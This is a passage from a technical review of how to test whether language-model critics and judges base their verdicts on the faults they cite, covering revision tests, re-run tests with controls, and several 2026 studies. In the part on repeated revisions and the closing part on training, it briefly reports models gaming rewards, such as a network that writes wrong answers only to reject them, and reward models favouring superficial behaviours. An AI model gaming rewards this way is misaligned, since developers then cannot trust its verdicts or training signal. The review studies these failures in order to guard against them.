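The reviser's ability also affects the result. When Kim and colleagues gave the same critiques to larger revisers, those models followed them more closely and improved their responses more. A larger critic wrote critiques that a judge rated more highly, but the revisions improved little on average. A sound critique can therefore fail the test because the reviser can't carry it out. It helps to train the critic with the model that will revise from its critiques. An 8-billion-parameter policy gained 3.63 points from a critic trained with that policy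 as the reviser, and 2.29 from one trained with a smaller Llama model.

### Repeating the revision

One revision is a noisy measure, because the reviser may succeed or fail by chance. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose sampling n revisions and using the share that are correct, k/n, to estimate the critique's quality. Their aim is to distinguish good critiques from lucky guesses. The reward is

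reward = 0.7 × (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if not) + w × k/n

where w is 0.7 if the critic rejects the answer and 0.1 if it approves it. When the original answer is wrong, a rejection earns 1.4 if every revision succeeds and 0.7 if none does. But the formula is also generous to some mistakes. A critic that wrongly rejects a right answer earns 0.7 if every revision keeps it right, almost as much as the 0.8 it would earn by approving the answer. RefCritic avoids this by counting revisions only after a correct rejection.

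Testing each critique with several revisions makes comparisons between critiques more reliable. Suppose a useful critique leads to a correct revision 60 per cent of the time and an empty critique does so 20 per cent of the time. With one revision each, the useful critique scores higher in only 48 per cent of comparisons, and most of the rest are ties. With five revisions each, it scores higher in about 86 per cent.

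To save compute, Yang, Wang and colleagues used only one revision per critique. Adding the revision term still improved both the model's answers and its critiques on maths problems. Polezhaev and colleagues compared one continuation with five and found similar final performance, probably because training averages over many critiques. Using several continuations matters more when assessing a single critique.

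Yang, Wang and colleagues also found a problem with letting one network write both answers and critiques. When they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, it seemed to learn to write wrong answers, which is easy, and then reject them all. A revision test has a similar weakness if it rewards improvement over the original, since a worse first answer leaves more room to improve. Critique-RL and Caddie avoid this by freezing the model that writes the first answer.

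Repeating the revision removes chance variation but doesn't test whether the critique is true. A false complaint about the bridge's designer might lead the reviser to reread the article and correct the wrong opening year. If this happens in every revision, the complaint gets a perfect score.

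## Re-running the critic on a corrected output

A critique can pass the revision test even if the fault it names did not affect the verdict. To check whether it did, a researcher can correct only that fault and have the same critic judge the output again. If the bridge summary failed because it was 12 words too long, a version within the limit but otherwise unchanged should do better. This re-run test requires control over what the critic reads but not access to its weights.

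### The procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Run the critic and record its verdict and each fault that the critique gives as a reason.
2. Have a person or another model correct one of these faults and leave everything else alone.
3. Have an independent checker confirm that the fault is gone, that no other fault disappeared with it, and that no new one appeared.
4. Run the same critic with the same instructions on the corrected output, in a fresh context that contains neither the first critique nor any sign of an edit.
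5. Compare the verdicts.

The independent check matters because an edit can change more than the fault it was meant to fix. Someone who cuts the bridge summary from 62 words to 48 might also delete the clause with the wrong opening year. If the critic then passed the summary, the original length would seem to have caused the first verdict, when the cause may have been the wrong year. Other faults can't be corrected in isolation. Making a dull essay interesting requires rewriting much of it, and *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), which tests judges with small edits, acknowledges that its method can't measure qualities of this kind.

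The same study notes that a change may affect a judge's assessment without changing its verdict, because the available verdicts are too coarse. Suppose shortening the summary raises the critic's probability of "pass" from 0.05 to 0.40. The more likely verdict is still "fail", but length clearly mattered. Comparing probabilities, or the share of repeated runs that end in a pass, can show effects that don't appear in a single pair of verdicts.

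### Three controls

A change of verdict after the correction could have other causes, so the test needs controls.

- **Repeated runs on the unchanged output** show how often the verdict changes by chance.
- **An irrelevant edit**, such as replacing "constructed" with "built", shows whether any change to the text can alter the verdict.
- **Inserting the fault into an output that passes** tests the fault by itself. For example, a researcher could pad an accurate 48-word summary to 62 words without adding anything false, and see whether the critic now fails it.

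Suppose a developer collects 200 outputs that a critic failed for being too long, then runs the critic again on three versions of each.

| Version | Passes out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20 | 10% |
| Irrelevant edit | 30 | 15% |
| Length corrected | 110 | 55% |

Some unchanged outputs pass when the critic is re-run because its verdicts vary. This is more common because the developer chose outputs that had failed the first time. An output that the critic fails in 60 per cent of runs gets into the sample if it fails the first run, and then has a 40 per cent chance of passing the next.

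The irrelevant edit is the fairer baseline, because it includes both chance and the effect of being edited. Correcting the length produced 40 percentage points more passes than that, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points. If the correction always leads to a pass when length was the cause, and the remaining outputs flip 15 per cent of the time anyway, the share s of verdicts that depended on length satisfies

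0.55 = s + 0.15(1 − s)

and s is about 0.47. The raw flip rate of 55 per cent would overstate how often the critique gave the real reason.

### More than one reason to fail

The bridge summary has two faults, so the result of shortening it depends on what the critic penalises. The table shows how four imaginary, perfectly consistent critics would judge four versions.

| Version | Fails for length only | Fails for a wrong date only | Fails for either fault | Fails only if both are present |
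|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 words, wrong year | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 48 words, wrong year | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 62 words, right year | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 48 words, right year | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

If length was the only reason for the fail, shortening the summary turns it into a pass. But a good critic would also fail the shortened version, because the year is still wrong. Its complaint about length could still have been faithful, since length alone would have been enough to fail the summary. A critic that ignores length also fails both versions, so correcting the length doesn't distinguish the two critics. Correcting the year and leaving the summary at 62 words does, because only the critic that checks length would fail it.

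Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied this problem in decisions made by exact rules. In one example, a family applies for public housing with assets above the limit and a home of its own, either of which disqualifies it. A language model explains that the assets are too high. This is true, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be turned down because of the home. Fixing the problem named in one reason can reverse such a decision only if that reason shares a fact with every other reason. In six of the seven rule systems studied, at least 95 per cent of the denials with several reasons could not be reversed by fixing any single one.

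The study then scored 141,750 explanations from 20 language models by whether changing the facts they cited could reverse the decision. For small models, whether an explanation gave a true reason predicted this score well when the denial had only one reason (AUC 0.93), but no better than guessing when it had several (AUC 0.49). Asking for every rule behind the denial raised the share of explanations that cited enough facts by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models with room to improve.

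These results show that a true and relevant reason can fail a re-run test that corrects only that fault. They don't measure how faithful critics are, because these models were explaining decisions that a program had made. A researcher can therefore ask the critic for every fault that would justify failing the output, and correct them all. If the verdict is still "fail", the critique probably left out a reason. If it becomes "pass", the researcher can put the faults back one at a time to see which are enough to cause a fail.

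### How often verdicts change

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applied a version of the test to language models that decide whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. Each model read a patient's record and the trial's criteria. When it rejected a patient, a second model edited the record so that the stated reasons no longer held. A third checked that the edit dealt with those reasons, left other relevant facts alone, created no new obstacle and made medical sense. The original model then judged the edited record. The study calls its measure PivotalFlipRate:

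PivotalFlipRate = (1/n) Σ I[dⱼ ≠ d′ⱼ]

Here n is the number of cases with a valid edit, dⱼ is the original decision in case j, d′ⱼ is the decision after the edit, and I is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they don't. A system whose stated reasons fully determined its decisions would score 100 per cent.

| System | Underlying model | PivotalFlipRate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons at length about all the criteria, then decides | GPT-4.1 | 65.0% |
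| TrialGPT | GPT-4.1 | 61.1% |
| Reasons at length about all the criteria, then decides | GPT-5 | 59.5% |
| Judges each criterion, decides, and lists what would have to change | GPT-4.1 | 57.7% |
| Judges each criterion, then decides | GPT-4.1 | 48.9% |
| ZSPM | GPT-4.1 | 26.6% |

Even the best language-model system kept its rejection in more than a third of cases after every reason it gave had been removed. More accurate systems weren't necessarily more faithful. The system in the fifth row had a higher F1 score (a measure of accuracy in identifying eligible patients) than the one in the first row, 0.884 against 0.721, but its decisions changed less often.

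A rejection that survives the edit might mean that the reasons were incomplete, that they weren't the real ones, or that the edit was bad. A clinician judged about 80 per cent of a sample of the edits valid. Invalid edits bias the flip rate only if they are more common in one group, flips or non-flips, than in the other. For example, if 65 of 100 decisions flip, and the edits are valid for 90 per cent of flips but only 60 per cent of non-flips, the flip rate among valid edits is 58.5/(58.5 + 21), or about 74 per cent. The clinician saw only 7 to 10 edits from each group per system, too few for a precise correction. PivotalFlipRate also includes chance flips, which would make the systems look more faithful than they are. The study tested only changes from "ineligible" to "eligible", so it did not test the equivalent of inserting a fault into a passing output.

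The study's own system, VERDICT, avoids the problem by deriving the decision and its reasons from the same calculation. A language model translates the criteria and the record into logical formulas. A solver then computes the decision and the smallest set of changes that would reverse it, so those changes always reverse the decision within the formulas. The language model can still mistranslate the text, which caused wrong decisions in 10 of 363 cases. A critic could check word limits and required content this way, but not whether an essay is convincing, because nobody has a formula for that.

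*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) found that its judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, responded much less to changes in the text. For each of 500 medical conversations from HealthBench, a model wrote one answer that met a given rubric criterion and another that violated it. The judge correctly passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7 per cent of the 493 valid pairs.

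This test fell short of a full re-run because the model wrote the two answers separately, so they could differ in many ways, and some may not have met or violated the criterion as intended. The criterion also came from the rubric, not from a fault the judge had named. But a critic that often gives the same verdict whether or not a criterion is met can't be relying on that criterion, even if its critique cites it. The result applies to a small, older judge model, and stronger critics may do much better.

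### Changing the standard instead of the output

Editing the criterion avoids the side effects of editing the output, because the output stays the same. If the bridge summary failed only because it was longer than 50 words, raising the limit to 70 should make it pass.

Bagaria and colleagues also reversed the meaning of the criterion for 1,000 conversations and left the answers unchanged. The judge reversed its verdict for 16.8 per cent of answers from one model and 32.2 per cent of answers from another. The researchers trained a classifier to predict verdicts from the criterion alone, and it did better than chance. The classifier could have succeeded because some criteria are harder to meet, but this wouldn't explain why a verdict stays the same when the criterion is reversed.

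For a critic that gives scores, a researcher can also measure whether a change has an effect of the right size. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EDIT*, did this with models that mark school exams. They changed the mark scheme in ways that made the new correct mark easy to calculate, then computed

rule sensitivity = change in the model's mark / change in the correct mark

A value of 1 means the model followed the new rule exactly. Across six kinds of change, the untrained model's average error, measured as the distance from 1, was 0.41. The researchers' fine-tuning method reduced it to 0.29. Models did well when the researchers moved the boundaries between mark bands, but not when they changed the total number of marks available. The best model's average error was 0.50 for that change. With an error of 0.50, the model's mark rises by 2 or 6 when the correct mark rises by 4.

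A score of zero stays at zero under all of these changes, so the researchers left zeros out of the ratio and reported them separately. Otherwise, a model that scored many answers zero could look unresponsive even if it applied the rules well to the rest.

Later reinforcement learning made the model's marks more accurate but slightly increased the average error in rule sensitivity, to 0.30. Training a model to give correct marks under the usual scheme therefore doesn't guarantee that it will respond correctly when the scheme changes.

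### A real effect of an imaginary fault

A flip that survives the controls is evidence that the critique is faithful, but not that it is sound. For example, suppose the critic miscounts a 49-word summary as 53 words and fails it for being too long. If an editor cuts the summary to 45 words, the critic counts 49 and passes it. The critic's stated reason did drive its verdict, but the original summary was never too long. Training with this critic would teach the policy to write shorter summaries than the user asked for.

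The trial-matching study probably contains a real case of this. A 10-year-old boy had symptoms of sleep apnoea and was eligible for a trial according to the reference label. The system in the table's fifth row rejected him for his age because the criteria didn't say that the trial accepted children. If a researcher changed his age to 40 and the system then accepted him, the re-run test would correctly show that the explanation was faithful, even though the trial had no rule against children.

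If the editor can't find the fault that the critic named, it should therefore report this instead of making some change that satisfies the critic. A meta-verifier can also check that the fault is real before the edit. The re-run test is most useful for critiques that pass this check, because it can show which of several real faults affected the verdict.

### Leniency after a repair

A critic may pass a corrected output because it has just seen a repair, whatever the repair changed. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) gave three open models maths solutions that people had verified as correct, and counted how often the models raised a false alarm by reporting an error. In one condition, the context already contained a completed exchange in which the model had checked a solution to a different problem and been asked to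 repair it. In the comparison condition, the earlier exchange was equally long but involved no checking. The new task was identical in both, character for character.

Including the earlier check and repair lowered the false-alarm rate for all three models with all five wordings, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. With the main wording, the three models' rates fell by 4.0, 3.6 and 8.8 points. Without any earlier exchange, their rates were 18.5, 23.2 and 69.1 per cent.

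The models became more lenient without becoming measurably better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. They also detected slightly fewer errors in incorrect solutions. The change still helped overall in this experiment because the models had been too strict. The researchers examined 50 of one model's false alarms and found that 41 were mistaken. In a re-run test, though, the same leniency would produce extra passes that look like evidence of faithfulness.

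An earlier exchange about a solution with a real error lowered one model's false-alarm rate by a further 4.1 to 5.9 points. This setup is closer to what happens when a critic fails an output, sees the correction and judges it again in the same conversation. The other two models showed no consistent further reduction. When two of the models were allowed to reason before answering, their false-alarm rates fell to about 6 per cent. The earlier repair then lowered those rates by only 1.1 and 1.3 points, a similar proportional reduction.

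The effect did not appear in every model. The researchers had excluded two other models whose false-alarm rates didn't change when they were told to be stricter or more lenient. After the earlier repair, one showed no clear change, and the other's false-alarm rate rose by 1.6 points. The experiments also used repairs of a different problem, so they don't measure the effect of seeing a repair of the output the critic is judging.

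Running the critic in a fresh context is the simplest protection, as long as the corrected output doesn't contain a note such as "shortened as requested". If the researcher can't clear the critic's memory, they can present the irrelevant edit as a repair too. Any general leniency towards repaired work should then affect both versions, and subtracting one flip rate from the other should remove most of it.

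### When only the critic sees an improvement

*VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports what can happen without an irrelevant-edit control. Its critic looks for physically impossible events in AI-generated video, such as a ball passing through a wall. When it finds one, a model rewrites the prompt to address the fault, the video generator makes a new clip from the same random seed, and the critic judges the new clip.

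The critic flagged 87 of 589 clips. After the rewrite, it gave a higher plausibility score to 63 of those 87, and changed its verdict to "plausible" for 49 of the 65 it had called implausible. An automatic rater that had no part in the process found no improvement. Its average score for physical realism across all 589 clips went from 3.59 to 3.58 out of 5. Since most clips weren't flagged, that average could hide a small effect, but not a large one. If the flagged clips had improved by a full point each and the others had stayed the same, the average would have risen by 0.15.

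Xu and colleagues offer two explanations. The rewrites may have improved something that the critic can measure and the other rater can't, or they may have raised the critic's score without improving the clips. Chance could also account for some of the flips. The critic had flagged only about 15 per cent of the original clips, so a new clip would have a good chance of passing even if the rewrite didn't fix the fault. That chance would be lower if the flagged prompts were harder than average. Making another clip from the original prompt with a different seed would help measure how many flips are due to chance.

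The result is also weak evidence of whether the critic's stated reasons determined its verdicts, because the generator replaced the whole clip. A ball that no longer passes through the wall may also have a different colour, speed and background. A proper re-run test would change only the collision.

### Uses in training

Almost all of this evidence comes from evaluating critics. No published training run appears to reward a critic for changing its verdict when the fault it named is corrected. Kazemi Rad and colleagues' reward for AdaGuard also compares two verdicts, but it removes the critic's reasoning instead of correcting the text being judged.

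The closest method, from *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), trains a language model to explain why a separate scalar reward model scores one response above another. Each explanation identifies a behaviour, such as giving exact dates. Another model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and the frozen reward model scores both edited versions. The explanation counts as successful if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. Direct preference optimization then trains the explainer to favour successful explanations over unsuccessful ones.

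Across three reward models and three explainers, the share of explanations that passed both checks rose from 25–40 per cent to 38–48 per cent. If irrelevant edits were equally likely to raise or lower a score, about a quarter of explanations would pass both checks by chance. He and colleagues also used the explainer to find superficial behaviours that the reward models favoured. They added these to responses that people had rejected, then trained the reward models to keep preferring the better responses. This made the reward models more resistant to reward hacking on benchmarks. A developer could use a re-run test in the same way, to find a critic's shortcuts and train it not to rely on them.

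Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models to explain their own decisions. In one of their examples, a question asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to help. The researchers insert the word "secretly" and ask again. If the answer changes to taking credit for the work, a faithful explanation should mention the inserted word. If the answer stays the same, the explanation shouldn't cite it. With GRPO, they used the reward

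r = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion exactly when it changed the answer, and 0 otherwise

Training raised the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it from almost zero to 0.66 on the kinds of question used in training and 0.69 on new ones. Models fine-tuned to predict which insertions would affect them did so about as well, but their explanations still left those insertions out. Training on inserted random words did little to help models disclose that a user's stated opinion had influenced them.

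These models were answering general questions, but the same reward could apply to a critic, with a fault or an irrelevant detail as the insertion. The critic would also need a separate reward for correct verdicts, because otherwise it could receive the full reward by passing every output and never mentioning the insertion.

Two other methods edit the reasoning instead of the output. Wu and colleagues looked for the step in a model's reasoning that moved its mark furthest from the examiner's. They had the model rewrite that step and continue from there, and kept the rewrite if at least one continuation reached the right mark. Fine-tuning on these examples and on marking that was right from the start raised agreement with examiners on a public set of exam answers from 0.73 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the test for keeping a rewrite doesn't check whether the rewritten step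 led to the right mark.

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, applied a similar idea to agents that had failed a task. They replaced one step at a time and called a step responsible if any of three replacements led to success. This repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7 per cent. They re-ran the rest of the attempt only for the coding tasks, which supplied 201 of the repairs. For the other tasks, a model predicted the outcome. Some repairs may also be due to luck, because each attempt gets many tries. An attempt with five steps gets fifteen replacements, and if each had a 5 per cent chance of succeeding for unrelated reasons, at least one would succeed 54 per cent of the time. Bonagiri and colleagues propose using the pairs of faulty and corrected steps as training data, but their experiments measure the repairs, not the effect of training on the pairs.

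Rewarding a critic simply for changing its verdict after a correction could make it worse. In the earlier table, the critic that fails summaries only for length would get the full reward, because it always changes its verdict when someone corrects the length. The critic that also checks the date would get nothing for its complaint about length, because it rightly keeps failing the shortened summary for the wrong date. The reward would favour critics that check only one thing. To avoid this, a developer would have to correct all the named faults together, and also reward the critic for correct verdicts and for naming real faults.

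The compute required is another obstacle. Running the critic four times on each of four versions (unchanged, irrelevantly edited, corrected, and a passing output with the fault inserted) takes 16 runs per critique, plus the edits and their checks, whereas ordinary training needs one run per output. Periodically testing a few hundred of the policy's latest outputs would take far less compute and would show whether the critic still relies on the reasons it gives as those outputs change.
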